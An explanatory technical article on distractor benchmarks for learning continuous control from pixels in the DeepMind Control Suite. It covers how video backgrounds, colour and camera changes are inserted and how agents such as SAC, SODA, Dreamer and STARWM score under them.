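# Distractor benchmarks for visual continuous control: video backgrounds, colour changes and camera changes in the DeepMind Control Suite

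## Learning control from images, and why distractors were added

The DeepMind Control Suite, usually called DM Control, is a set of simulated robot tasks that the AI company DeepMind released in 2018. Researchers use it to test reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The robots are simple jointed figures in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In Walker Walk, a two-legged figure must walk forward. In Cartpole Swingup, a cart must slide back and forth until the pole hinged to it stands upright. In Ball in Cup Catch, a cup must catch a ball hanging from it on a string. The tasks are called continuous control because the agent outputs a few continuous numbers at each moment, such as the torque at each joint.

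An agent can learn these tasks from the simulator's readings or from camera images. Distractor benchmarks use camera images. They keep the robot, its physics and its reward the same but change the image, for example by playing a video in place of the plain sky, making the checkerboard floor look like gravel, or tilting the camera. In this literature, a distractor is any variation in the image that is irrelevant to the task and that the agent cannot influence.

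Each simulator step in DM Control gives a reward between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return (the total reward in one episode) ranges from 0 to 1,000. The agent repeats each action it chooses over multiple steps. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) repeated each action twice in Walker Walk and eight times in Cartpole Swingup, so the agent made 125 decisions in each Cartpole Swingup episode.

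### From state to image to action

The state is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, that holds everything an agent needs to choose well. The image is a rendering of the state. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, write this as o = φ(s), where o is the observation, s is the state and φ is an emission function. The physics updates the state and the reward depends on the state, so changing the image affects neither.

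An agent that learns from pixels has to infer something like the state s from the observation o. One frame is not enough, because a still picture of a leg in mid-air does not show which way the leg is swinging. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, therefore give the agent three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers per observation, from which it can infer velocity and acceleration. An encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, compresses these numbers into a short vector (50 numbers in the networks of both Stone and colleagues and Grigsby and Qi), and the rest of the agent uses this vector in place of the state.

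Most of the work on these benchmarks builds on one learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. It trains two kinds of network on top of the encoder. The actor outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for each action and draws the action from it. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a on seeing o, a quantity written Q(o, a). The agent stores each experience (image, action, reward r, next image o′) in a large buffer, and training replays random batches from it. For each one, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the target

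r + γ [Q(o′, a′) − α log π(a′ | o′)],

where a′ is a new action drawn from the actor, π is the probability the actor gives to it, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The term with α pays a bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent exploring and explains the word "soft". In practice there are two critics, and the target uses the lower of their estimates, since a single critic tends to be too optimistic. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critics rate highly.

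In the versions that Stone and colleagues and Grigsby and Qi use, the encoder is trained mainly on the critic's error. This favours encoding anything in the image that helps predict reward, whether or not it is part of the robot.

Reward is also a weak signal for training an image encoder. Yarats and colleagues ran soft actor-critic on images and on the true state. In Walker Walk, it reached a return of 33 from images and 974 from the state. In Reacher Easy, where an arm has to touch a target, the returns were 121 and 953. The algorithm could solve both tasks, but it could not learn a good encoder from reward alone in the time given. Their remedy was to train the encoder to reconstruct the image as well, as an autoencoder does.

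Random crop, a simpler remedy, soon did as well or better. It shifts or trims each image by a few pixels before the agent learns from it. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, for example, render frames at 100 by 100 pixels and cut out a random 84-by-84 window, using the same window for every frame in a stack to preserve the apparent motion. The shift changes many of the input values but not the robot's pose. Stone and colleagues found that random crop raised soft actor-critic's mean return at 500,000 simulator steps from 265 to 836 on six plain tasks. But when Grigsby and Qi tried eleven distortions on Walker Walk, rotations and flips slowed learning considerably, and even random crop did worse when they widened the shift from 4 pixels to 12.

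By 2020, agents could learn the plain suite's tasks from pixels about as well as from the state, so it was natural to ask what their encoders had learned.

### Changing the picture and nothing else

A distractor benchmark replaces the rendering function φ with another and leaves the dynamics and the reward unchanged. An agent that read the true state would earn the same return under every rendering, so any drop in a pixel agent's return comes from how it infers the state from images.

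The new image must still show what the old one showed. If the camera turns far enough to hide a leg, even perfect perception can't recover the lost return, which is why Grigsby and Qi kept their camera shifts small. With a moving background, the image depends on both the state and the current video frame, which changes independently of the state. The agent's task is the same, but its input now includes a second process that changes as much as the first.

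To measure the damage, Grigsby and Qi define the generalization error as the share of the training return that an agent loses on the test images:

generalization error = (training return − mean test return) / training return.

Suppose an agent earns 900 on the plain Walker Walk, and 600, 300 and 0 on three repainted versions. Its mean test return is 300, so the error is (900 − 300) / 900, or about 67%. Grigsby and Qi trained a soft actor-critic agent with random crop on the plain images, then tested it without further learning on 100 random redesigns of the scene. Its return in Walker Walk fell from 919.3 to 28.0, an error of 97.0%.

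The ratio allows a comparison between agents that started from different levels, but it can mislead without the returns. In the same Walker Walk test, CURL, an agent that learns its encoder by matching different crops of the same image, fell from 622.7 to 25.3. Its error of 95.9% looks slightly better than the other agent's, although its returns were lower both before and after. The error also cannot always reach 100%. In Cartpole Balance, where the pole starts upright, all three agents ended between 212 and 233, regardless of their training scores. That is probably close to the return without purposeful control, and it caps the error at a little under 80%.

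### Why the plain suite cannot test filtering

The plain suite keeps the lighting, background and camera set-up fixed. Stone and colleagues point out that every change in the image therefore reflects a change in a state variable that matters to the task. So an encoder that retains everything that moves will produce much the same vector as one that retains only what is relevant to reward, and both will get the same score on the benchmark.

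This holds even when the view moves. In Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, the camera follows the robot, so the floor pattern slides past as the robot advances. That motion is therefore also information about the state.

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) makes the same observation about MuJoCo and Atari tasks in general. A method that trains its encoder to reconstruct the image has to represent everything that changes in the image. This is no problem on a still background, where only the robot changes, but a car's camera also records clouds, buildings and shadows, which the reconstruction must include. In the paper's experiments, SLAC, which learns a world model (a learned simulator of the environment) by reconstruction, generally did best on plain DM Control. With natural videos in the background, the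 paper's own method overtook it, which could not be predicted from the scores on plain backgrounds. That method groups images by the rewards they lead to and reconstructs nothing.

A benchmark can also fail to test vision because agents can earn reward without using the images. When Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, put videos behind four MuJoCo robots from another collection, OpenAI Gym, the scores hardly changed. They suspected that the agents were not using the images, so they replaced the images with random noise. Two standard algorithms still learned equally good policies. The agents had found a rhythm of movement that earned reward without any feedback, which is called open-loop control. The researchers left these tasks out of the benchmark they proposed and recommended the noise test to others.

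Pixel agents on DM Control do not seem to ignore the image, at least not on the tasks that Grigsby and Qi tested. An agent that did would earn the same return whatever the floor looked like, but theirs lost nearly all of their return when the floor's appearance changed. They were using the image, but choosing the wrong actions from it.

### Observational overfitting

An agent that learns from images can mistakenly rely on features that were correlated with high reward in training but do not cause it. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its common name, observational overfitting.

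Song and colleagues' leading example comes from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earned reward for moving to the right. Maps of which pixels drove its decisions highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which advance as the level goes on. When the researchers showed the agent only the scoreboard, it still reached the full training score. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which drift backwards as the character runs forwards and so also indicate progress through the level.

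Song and colleagues describe the image as a combination of two parts, f(s) and g(s). Both derive from the state, but f is the same in every version of the environment and g differs between versions. Within a single version, a controller can use either part. For example, a cart's position x might be visible both directly and through a background feature b that equals x throughout training. A controller that pushes the cart back with force −k[αx + (1 − α)b] then behaves identically for every α, because the bracket always equals x, so training does not favour any value of α. If the background changes so that b no longer equals x, only the controller with α = 1 still works.

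This is a scaled-down form of their experiment on the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem with linear dynamics. In that experiment, the reliable part of the observation had 100 numbers and the unreliable part had 1,000. The gap between training and test grew roughly with the square root of the size of the unreliable part. For a one-step version of the problem, they also prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the reliance on g. These results may not carry over to deep networks and real images, but they are a concern for DM Control, where floor and sky fill much of a typical frame.

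Later work uses the term ambiguously. Song and colleagues require the misleading feature to track progress, and they distinguish their set-up from earlier benchmarks in which a background merely changes. Grigsby and Qi reason more broadly that since their test scenes differ only in appearance, any generalization error must come from overfitting to irrelevant visual features. That does not quite follow in the narrower sense, because an encoder that never used the sky as a cue may still produce a useless vector when the sky fills with shapes unlike anything in its training. A low test score does not distinguish an agent that learned a false cue from one that never learned what to disregard.

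Hansen and Wang report that their baseline agents on DM Control tended to rely on the robot's shadow, which moves with the robot in training but may disappear when a video replaces the floor. They conjecture that this helps explain why returns collapse in their hardest video setting, but they don't measure how much of the loss it causes.

### Distractors and domain randomization

Roboticists had already spent some years training agents in simulators with random textures, colours and lights. They hoped that an agent used to these changes would treat the real world as one more variation. This method, called domain randomization, can produce images that look just like those in a distractor benchmark.

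Stone and colleagues treat domain randomization as part of the solution and distractors as part of the problem. In domain randomization, the designer chooses the variation, generates as much of it as training requires, and switches it off afterwards. With distractors, the agent cannot affect the variation or sample more of it at will, and has to cope with it during evaluation.

The same colour changes can serve as a test or as part of the solution, and a reader of results needs to know which. Hansen and Wang test agents on randomly recoloured scenes, and they include a baseline trained on scenes from the same distribution. For this baseline the recolouring is domain randomization, so its score on new colours would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Its scores on video backgrounds, which it did not see in training, are better evidence, and they are mixed. It scored 520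 in Walker Walk against 606 for an agent with random crop only, and 524 in Cartpole Swingup against 373, with wide spreads between runs. Data augmentation that recolours images inside the learning algorithm is also part of the solution, and Grigsby and Qi call it a kind of self-generated domain randomization.

### The family of benchmarks

This line of benchmarks began in 2018, when Zhang and colleagues replaced the black background of Atari games with clips of driving cars from Kinetics, a large collection of online videos. In their 2020 work on bisimulation, Zhang and colleagues put Kinetics videos behind the robots of DM Control. PAD, also from 2020, is a method that keeps adapting a trained agent to the images it receives at test time. It came with its own tests on new colours and video backgrounds.

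Each group had made these test conditions for its own method. Grigsby and Qi then built DMC Remastered as a benchmark for general use. Earlier researchers had mostly replaced background pixels after rendering, but Grigsby and Qi changed the simulator's graphical assets, which let them vary the lights and camera as well. Hansen and Wang published the DMControl Generalization Benchmark with fixed test settings for colour and video. Stone and colleagues wanted all methods to be tested on the same distractions, and their suite combines camera, colour and background changes, each with an adjustable strength. Later, RL-ViGen added driving, navigation and manipulation, and DMC-VB supplied recorded episodes for agents that learn without acting.

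| Benchmark | Year | What changes in the image | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-video benchmarks | 2018 | Driving videos as background | 16 Atari games (4 MuJoCo robots tried, then left out) |
| Deep bisimulation tests | 2020 | Drifting circles or Kinetics videos as background | 9 from DM Control |
| PAD tests | 2020 | Colours, video backgrounds | Selection from DM Control |
| DMC Remastered | 2020 | Floor, background, body colour, camera, light | 24 from DM Control |
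| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | 2020 | Colours and video backgrounds, two levels of each | 5 from DM Control |
| Distracting Control Suite | 2021 | Camera, colours, video backgrounds, alone or combined | 6 from DM Control |
| RL-ViGen | 2023 | Appearance, light, camera, scene layout, robot body | Locomotion, manipulation, driving, navigation |
| DMC-VB | 2024 | Static and dynamic distractors in recorded episodes | Locomotion and navigation |

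Walker Walk appears in most of the DM Control suites, but its scores cannot be compared across them because the videos, camera ranges and training differ. Hansen and Wang train their agents only on plain images, while Stone and colleagues report results both for agents trained on plain images and for agents trained with distractors from the start.

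## How video backgrounds are inserted and what they do to agents

A researcher can put a video behind a simulated robot either by painting over background pixels after the simulator has drawn the frame, or by changing the scene before the simulator draws it. The choice determines whether the floor and horizon stay visible and whether the robot casts a shadow. An agent may have learned to use any of these, so two benchmarks that both play a video in the background can test rather different things.

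### Painting over the finished frame

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues added video backgrounds to Atari frames after the game had rendered them. Their program replaced the pixels that were exactly black (red, green and blue all zero) with pixels from a video frame. Everything else, such as the player's ship or the score, stayed the same. Consecutive game frames used consecutive frames of the same video, so the background moved as it had in the original clip.

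A mask of this kind recognises the background only by its colour. It would find nothing to replace in a game with a blue background, and it would fill any pure black patch on a character with video. The researchers therefore chose mainly games with black backgrounds. In their four MuJoCo tasks, the ground plane was also black, so the video replaced it and the robots moved with no visible ground. Those agents ignored the image, so the experiment can't show how much the missing ground would reduce the performance of an agent that uses it.

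The Atari agents did use the screen image, at least in most games. They trained with the video in place, and in some games they failed completely, while in others their scores fell only slightly. For a few games, Zhang and colleagues also filled the black areas with random noise that changed from frame to frame. Scores were highest on the black background, lower with noise and lowest with video. In Amidar, two of the algorithms came close to their usual scores with noise but dropped sharply with video. In Beamrider, every algorithm failed with both noise and video. Noise probably does less harm because it is independent from pixel to pixel and largely cancels out when a convolutional layer sums over neighbouring pixels, whereas a video has edges and shapes like those of the game's objects, which do not cancel out.

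Two years later, the bisimulation work of Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to nine DM Control tasks and added an easier background, a fixed number of coloured circles that drift like the molecules of an ideal gas and pass through one another without colliding. The bisimulation agent did about as well with the circles as on the plain background, while the other methods were already starting to do worse. The gap was wider with natural video. Difficulty seems to depend on more than the amount of motion, since the circles move all the time and are still fairly easy to ignore.

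### Replacing the sky inside the simulator

MuJoCo surrounds each scene with a skybox, a texture on the inside of a very large box, which is visible wherever no object blocks it. Stone and colleagues replace this texture with a video frame before the simulator renders the image. The renderer then draws the robot in front of the video, just as it does with the ordinary sky. This avoids errors from a separate mask and keeps the video behind the robot even when the camera moves.

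A video placed in the sky would not change the images in some DM Control tasks, such as Reacher, because the camera looks straight down and the floor hides the sky. Grigsby and Qi note that some of their own versions of the tasks show no background for this reason.

Stone and colleagues' solution was to make the floor transparent, by a different amount in each task:

- In Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, the opacity stays at 1.0, because the floor takes up little of the image and matters to the task.
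- In Ball in Cup Catch, Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin, it is 0.3.
- In Reacher Easy, it is 0, so the floor is invisible.

At an opacity of 0.3, each floor pixel is 30% floor and 70% whatever is behind it, so the floor is still visible but faint. Two squares of the floor pattern that used to differ by 100 levels of brightness now differ by 30, and the video behind them may vary by more than that.

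The same setting therefore changes much more of the image in Reacher than in Walker. Stone and colleagues present most of their results on single perturbations as averages over all six tasks, which combine tasks where the floor is still visible with tasks where it is not.

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on world models that are robust to distractors, uses a modified scene for most tasks. For Reacher, it still uses the older method of inserting video frames pixel by pixel behind the arm and the target, because the camera never sees the backdrop.

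### video_easy and video_hard

Hansen and Wang offer both options, named video_easy and video_hard. In video_easy, the video replaces only the skybox, so the floor, the horizon and the robot's shadow remain visible. In video_hard, the video replaces everything behind the robot. *Focus On What Matters* (2024), which tests a method for separating the robot from its background, describes the difference in Walker Walk as the removal of the floor and the walker's shadow. The robot still walks on a simulated floor, but the floor no longer appears in the image.

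| Set-up | Where the video appears | Floor | Horizon and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots, 2018 | In place of the ground plane | Gone | Gone |
| Distracting Control Suite: Walker, Cheetah | Sky | Fully visible | Visible |
| Distracting Control Suite: Cup, Cartpole, Finger | Sky, and through the floor | 30% opaque | Faint |
| Distracting Control Suite: Reacher | Everywhere behind the arm | Invisible | No horizon even in the plain task; no surface for shadows |
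| video_easy | Sky | Fully visible | Visible |
| video_hard | Everywhere behind the robot | Gone | Gone |

The names video_easy and video_hard no longer refer to a single protocol. Hansen and Wang use the videos only for testing. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) trains and tests its agents on video_easy, and *STARWM* trains its agents on video_hard. A score on video_easy may therefore come from an agent trained without video backgrounds or from one trained mostly with them.

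Results also transfer poorly from one video benchmark to another. The bisimulation agent, which had done best with Kinetics video backgrounds in 2020, scored only 32 in Walker Walk and 1 in Finger Spin when Pan and colleagues trained it on video_easy. They point out that their set-up differs from the original, so their result does not refute the earlier one. But the claim that an agent is "robust to video backgrounds" means little unless one knows which videos were used, how they were inserted and how the agent was trained.

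### Where the footage comes from

Three collections supply most of the videos, and none of them was made for testing robots.

Stone and colleagues take their backgrounds from DAVIS 2017, a collection of clips for video object segmentation, the task of tracing an object's outline through a video. The clips therefore tend to show a conspicuous subject, such as an animal or a vehicle, moving against scenery. There are 60 training clips, and Stone and colleagues keep another 30 for testing agents on backgrounds they have not seen. The clips are short. *STARWM*, which also uses the collection, reports 6,208 frames in the 90 clips, or about 69 each, while an agent in the Distracting Control Suite makes between 125 and 500 decisions in an episode. To fill an episode without a sudden cut, the suite plays a clip forwards and then backwards, repeatedly.

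Kinetics-400 is a dataset of online videos sorted into 400 classes of human action. For their 2018 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used 840 of its clips, which show people driving cars. They used the same clips for training and testing, so their agents never faced a wholly new background, although one of their arguments for natural video was that it allows a fair separation between training and testing.

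The 100 clips that come with video_hard are from RealEstate10K. *No RL, No Simulation* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, describes this collection as about 80,000 clips from 10,000 YouTube videos of property for sale, mostly indoors and between 1 and 10 seconds long. The rooms are largely still, but the camera moves through them, so every wall and table in view shifts at once. In a DAVIS clip, by contrast, the most noticeable motion is often one object moving against its surroundings, as a robot does against a plain sky.

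*Dream to Generalize* (2025), which tests a world model on both video_easy and video_hard, describes the video_easy clips as fairly simple, with little background motion. One clip that Pan and colleagues show has waves on the sea. The two settings therefore differ in footage as well as in the floor, and a drop in return from video_easy to video_hard reflects both changes. *Dream to Generalize* tests on clips from RealEstate10K and Kinetics-400, which adds another variant.

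None of the studies above tests the same agents, with the same floor, on DAVIS, Kinetics and RealEstate10K, so we can't tell from them whether a living room is a harder background than a motorway. Researchers have studied the order of the frames more closely.

### How little video is enough

A video can also fade in gradually. In one experiment, Stone and colleagues blended it with the original sky using a weight β_bg between 0 and 1, the difficulty scale for backgrounds:

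background pixel = β_bg × video pixel + (1 − β_bg) × sky pixel.

At a weight of 0 the sky is unchanged, and at 1 it is replaced entirely by video. If a sky pixel has a brightness of 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and the video pixel has a brightness of 200, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, which is 15 levels brighter than the original. At this weight, the change cannot exceed 25.5 levels, a tenth of the range, even when one pixel is black and the other is white. The video appears as a faint pattern on the sky, and a person could easily see the robot in front of it.

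Stone and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with QT-Opt, which has no actor and searches for the action its critic rates highest. They ran each algorithm without random crop, with one crop per image and with two, and trained the agents only on the plain tasks, for 500,000 simulator steps. The four versions with cropping had mean returns between 801 and 836 on the plain tasks. They then tested the agents with all 60 DAVIS clips at increasing weights, and the best agents lost half their return before the weight reached 0.1.

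The corresponding difficulty was 0.2 for camera changes and 0.6 for colour changes. A frozen video frame hurt performance about as much as a playing video, so the agents were not failing because of the motion.

The ranking of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 should be read with caution, because the three scales measure different things. A camera difficulty of 0.2 allows the viewpoint to swing by up to 18 degrees in each direction, which cannot be converted into a blending weight. Colours and backgrounds are easier to compare, since both scales limit how far pixel values may move. At a colour difficulty of 0.6, an object's colour can shift by up to 60% of the range in each channel. The agents tolerated this large change in the colour of whole objects, but failed at a much smaller change that added a pattern to the sky. This suggests that new edges and shapes hurt them more than the change in brightness. An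 encoder made of small convolutional filters responds mainly to local contrast, and a plain sky has almost none.

Some of the loss at very low weights may come from the floor rather than the video. The agents had trained on standard DM Control, which has an opaque floor, but four of the six tasks in the Distracting Control Suite make the floor partly or wholly transparent so that the video can show through. If the floor changed as soon as the test began, that change would have lowered scores even with hardly any video. The published curves are averages over all six tasks, so they cannot settle this. A curve for Walker Walk and Cheetah Run alone would settle it, because the floor stays opaque in those two tasks.

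### The first scores on video_easy and video_hard

Hansen and Wang took their natural-video tests from PAD, extended them to five tasks and used them to compare four methods: CURL, PAD, their own SODA, and RAD, which here is soft actor-critic with random crop. SODA trains the encoder to give a heavily altered image nearly the same vector as the original. All four methods build on soft actor-critic, use the same encoder design and train for 500,000 steps. The scores below are average returns over five training runs.

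| Task | Test setting | CURL | RAD | PAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | video_easy | 556 | 606 | 717 | 768 |
| Walker Walk | video_hard | 58 | 56 | 93 | 381 |
| Walker Stand | video_easy | 852 | 745 | 935 | 955 |
| Walker Stand | video_hard | 45 | 231 | 278 | 771 |
| Cartpole Swingup | video_easy | 404 | 373 | 521 | 758 |
| Cartpole Swingup | video_hard | 114 | 110 | 123 | 429 |

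Later methods have raised these numbers a great deal. The methods of 2020 did much worse on video_hard than on video_easy. In Walker Walk, CURL, RAD and PAD kept between 9% and 13% of their video_easy return on video_hard, and SODA kept half.

Scores on video_easy were a poor guide to scores on video_hard. In Walker Stand, where the robot only has to stay upright, CURL beat RAD on video_easy by 852 to 745, a lead within the spread between runs, which was 146 for RAD. On video_hard, CURL fell to 45 while RAD still scored 231, a reversal far outside that spread.

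On the other two tasks, the methods' scores differed widely even in video_easy. In Ball in Cup Catch, CURL scored 316, PAD 436, RAD 481 and SODA 875. In Finger Spin, where a two-jointed finger has to keep a body spinning, RAD scored 400, CURL 502, PAD 691 and SODA 695, so SODA had almost no advantage over PAD.

Much of SODA's lead came from the images it trained on. Its altered images were random overlays, which blend a photograph from a large collection of scenes into the whole frame. The formula is the same as for β_bg, with a weight of 0.5, except that the photograph covers the robot too. SODA's encoder was therefore trained at no less than five times the weight at which Stone and colleagues' agents lost half their return. Hansen and Wang also trained ordinary soft actor-critic on these overlays, without SODA's extra objective. On video_easy, this baseline scored 718 in Cartpole Swingup,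 against 373 for RAD and 758 for SODA. In Walker Stand it scored 960, matching SODA. SODA's objective appears to have contributed more in Ball in Cup Catch, where the baseline scored 713 and SODA scored 875.

Video backgrounds were also harder than random colours in a simulated task outside DM Control, where a robot arm pushes a cube to a target. Soft actor-critic with random crop had a return of 14.5 in training, 7.2 with random colours and 0.9 with video backgrounds. For SODA with overlays, the returns were 21.3, 18.0 and 13.9. Hansen and Wang also varied the camera, lighting and textures in both tests, so the drop from training is not due to video alone, but the two test scores can still be compared.

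### What disappears with the floor

The video covers more of the image in video_hard than in video_easy, including the floor. Covering the floor adds clutter and also removes information, some of which is relevant to the task when the agent controls a walking robot.

Removing the floor most clearly hides the walker's speed, which the reward in Walker Walk depends on. Since the camera follows the walker, the sliding floor pattern is the most direct sign of how fast it is moving. Without a floor, the agent has to infer its speed from the movement of the legs. The floor also shows where the ground is, and so whether a foot has landed and how far the body has sunk. The shadow, which Hansen and Wang's baselines tended to rely on, disappears too.

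Researchers disagree about whether an agent should have these cues. Stone and colleagues leave the floor opaque for Walker and Cheetah because they consider it relevant to the task. In *STARWM*, Zhang and colleagues choose video_hard to stop the agent from using a fixed texture as a "stable spatial reference". Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different tests. If the agent is entitled to use the floor, removing it breaks the rule that a distractor should leave everything relevant in view, and part of the drop in performance on video_hard comes from missing information rather than a failure to filter. If the agent should not depend on the floor, that drop is what the test should measure.

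Missing information can explain only part of the low scores. SODA earned 771 in Walker Stand on video_hard, so an agent can keep its balance without seeing the ground, and CURL's score of 45 must have some other cause. The *STARWM* agents, which train without a floor, also reach high returns on most of their tasks. The images still contain most of what an agent needs, but an agent that has always trained with a floor has had no reason to learn to do without one.

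In Cartpole Swingup, the camera is fixed and the cart slides from side to side in full view, so the agent can read the cart's position and the pole's angle directly from the image. The floor has no part in the task. If the loss on video_hard came mainly from missing information about the ground, scores should have fallen much less on Cartpole than on Walker. But PAD fell from 521 to 123, and RAD from 373 to 110. For these agents, the unfamiliar picture must have caused most of the loss, though the missing shadow may have contributed.

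The two explanations can't be separated in Walker Walk, because the change from video_easy to video_hard removes the floor, enlarges the video area and brings in livelier footage all at once. The drop also affects methods other than those from 2020. *Focus On What Matters* reports that all six of its baselines declined significantly on video_hard, including methods designed for generalization. A test that removed the floor and extended the plain sky would show how much an agent depends on the floor, without adding clutter. DMC Remastered has a similar control for a much smaller cue, a setting that changes only how visible the robot's reflection in the floor is. In most tasks this alters the image barely or not at all. Grigsby and Qi included it to catch extreme overfitting, since an agent that loses return there must have been relying on the reflection.

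## Moving backgrounds: coherent video, shuffled frames and look-alike robots

A background video changes constantly, but each frame looks much like the one before. This continuity can mislead an agent that learns by prediction. Many methods train an encoder or a world model to keep whatever helps forecast later images, on the assumption that anything predictable is part of the environment the agent has to handle. A car crossing the background is predictable, like the swing of a walker's leg, but the agent cannot affect the car and gains nothing by tracking it.

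In *STARWM*, Zhang and colleagues sort the contents of an image by whether they are predictable, whether the agent controls them and whether they affect the reward. The main cases in this kind of experiment compare as follows:

| Part of the image | Predictable | Controlled by the agent | Affects the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walker's leg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The target in Reacher | Yes | No | Yes |
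| A video played in order | Mostly | No | No |
| Video frames in random order | No | No | No |
| A recording of a second robot | Mostly | No | No |

A learner that keeps everything predictable would discard only the shuffled frames and would still keep the coherent video. It could discard the video too by keeping only what it controls, but it would then also lose the target it has to reach.

### Still and moving distractors

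The Distracting Control Suite has a static and a dynamic version of each distractor. A static background is one random video frame held for the whole episode, while a dynamic background plays the video from a random frame. Agents trained on plain images did about as badly with a static background as with a dynamic one, and Stone and colleagues found that motion made no difference for colours or cameras either. These agents probably failed on each unfamiliar frame separately, so it hardly mattered whether the frame changed.

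Motion helped when the backgrounds were present in training. With backgrounds from four clips, soft actor-critic with random crop reached 41% of its distraction-free return when the backgrounds were still and 75% when they moved. With eight clips, it reached 46% and 81%. For QT-Opt with random crop, motion raised the figure from 60% to 87% with four clips and from 54% to 83% with eight. Stone and colleagues suggest that moving backgrounds give the agent more variety, because it sees a new distraction in every frame instead of one per episode.

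Training for 500,000 simulator steps takes 500 episodes, and four DAVIS clips of average length contain about 276 frames. Even with still backgrounds, an agent therefore sees most of the frames at some point, but each one appears in only about two episodes. When the clips play, each frame appears in about 125 episodes, alongside many different poses and rewards. A still background can therefore identify its episode, and a critic may learn to associate that background with the reward. This resembles the observational overfitting that Song and colleagues describe. It would explain why motion helps even when the number of distinct images does not increase, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

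The evidence on moving cameras is less clear. Stone and colleagues report that training with a moving camera also gave higher scores than training with a fixed one. But at the only two difficulties for which they give numbers, 0.1 and 0.2, all four methods that used cropping did worse when the camera moved. At 0.1, for example, soft actor-critic with random crop kept 79% of its return with a static camera and 72% with a moving one. At 0.2, it kept 58% and 45%. If camera motion helps, it must do so at higher difficulties.

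When camera, colours and background all changed together, soft actor-critic and QT-Opt, both with random crop, did better with dynamic distractors than with static ones at the suite's easy difficulty, but worse at medium. At medium difficulty, soft actor-critic averaged 113 with static distractors and 89 with dynamic ones, while QT-Opt averaged 165 and 103. One possible reason is that a moving camera shifts the whole image, so the difference between two frames no longer shows which pixels belong to the robot.

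### Bouncing balls

The agents in these experiments learned their encoders from reward and did not have to predict images. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, tested agents that do learn by prediction, using both simple and complex moving backgrounds. The three agents shared the same basic world model and differed in how they trained its representation:

- Dreamer reconstructs the image.
- Momentum prediction forecasts how a slowly updated copy of the encoder will represent a later frame.
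- Li's own method takes the current state and the coming actions, and learns to tell patches of the true later frame from patches of other frames.

Li trained each agent for a million steps on Finger Spin, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, with three runs per task. On plain backgrounds, Li's method, Dreamer and momentum prediction eventually reached similar returns. Li then added coloured balls that moved around the background and bounced off the image edges. Momentum prediction stayed near its starting score on all three tasks. Dreamer still learned, but levelled off well below Li's method on Cheetah Run. With full-colour Kinetics videos, Li's method did best on every task, while Dreamer made little progress and momentum prediction remained close to random performance.

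Li hypothesises that momentum prediction can meet its objective by encoding the motion of the balls instead of the robot. This is plausible because a bouncing ball is very easy to predict, but Li did not check what the encoder had stored. Making the balls jump to random places would have tested the hypothesis, because their motion would then be useless for prediction.

The result also depends on the learner, since drifting circles had barely affected the reward-based bisimulation agent.

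### The same clips in order and shuffled

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of control with real video, playing the 100 clips of video_hard in two ways. In the ordered condition, the clip advances by one frame per simulator step and restarts when it ends. In the shuffled condition, each step shows a random frame from the same episode's clip. Both conditions use images from the same source, but the agent can predict the next image only in the ordered condition.

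They compared their own method, also called STARWM, with four other world models. DreamerV3 reconstructs the whole image. Denoised MDP divides its internal state according to what the agent controls and what affects the reward. Iso-Dream++, a successor to the method of Pan and colleagues, has separate branches for what the actions change and what they do not. R2-Dreamer reconstructs nothing and trains its representation to avoid redundancy. STARWM-R, a variant of STARWM, also uses reward to select which parts of the image to keep.

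The table gives mean returns over three runs, with ordered video first and shuffled frames second. The last column is the average of six ratios, each a return divided by DreamerV3's return on the plain version of the same task.

| Method | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Cartpole Swingup | Finger Spin | Ball in Cup Catch | Share of plain return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 327 / 517 | 95 / 191 | 73 / 213 | 160 / 144 | 218 / 391 | 118 / 23 | 21% / 32% |
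| Denoised MDP | 93 / 184 | 40 / 90 | 61 / 55 | 161 / 141 | 54 / 44 | 168 / 138 | 11% / 13% |
| Iso-Dream++ | 98 / 210 | 44 / 92 | 28 / 56 | 140 / 122 | 6 / 96 | 16 / 52 | 6% / 13% |
| R2-Dreamer | 936 / 158 | 472 / 57 | 427 / 150 | 652 / 140 | 600 / 98 | 359 / 239 | 72% / 17% |
| STARWM | 905 / 851 | 379 / 435 | 453 / 469 | 309 / 563 | 465 / 414 | 114 / 98 | 55% / 59% |
| STARWM-R | 857 / 873 | 503 / 536 | 405 / 432 | 771 / 651 | 391 / 460 | 304 / 303 | 66% / 67% |

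Neither ordered video nor shuffled frames is harder for every method. R2-Dreamer had the highest average score on ordered video, but it lost about three quarters of that score and fell below DreamerV3 when the frames were shuffled. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to R2-Dreamer's reliance on continuity over time. DreamerV3 scored higher with shuffled frames than with ordered video on four of the six tasks. A benchmark that used only one of the two conditions would miss this change in ranking.

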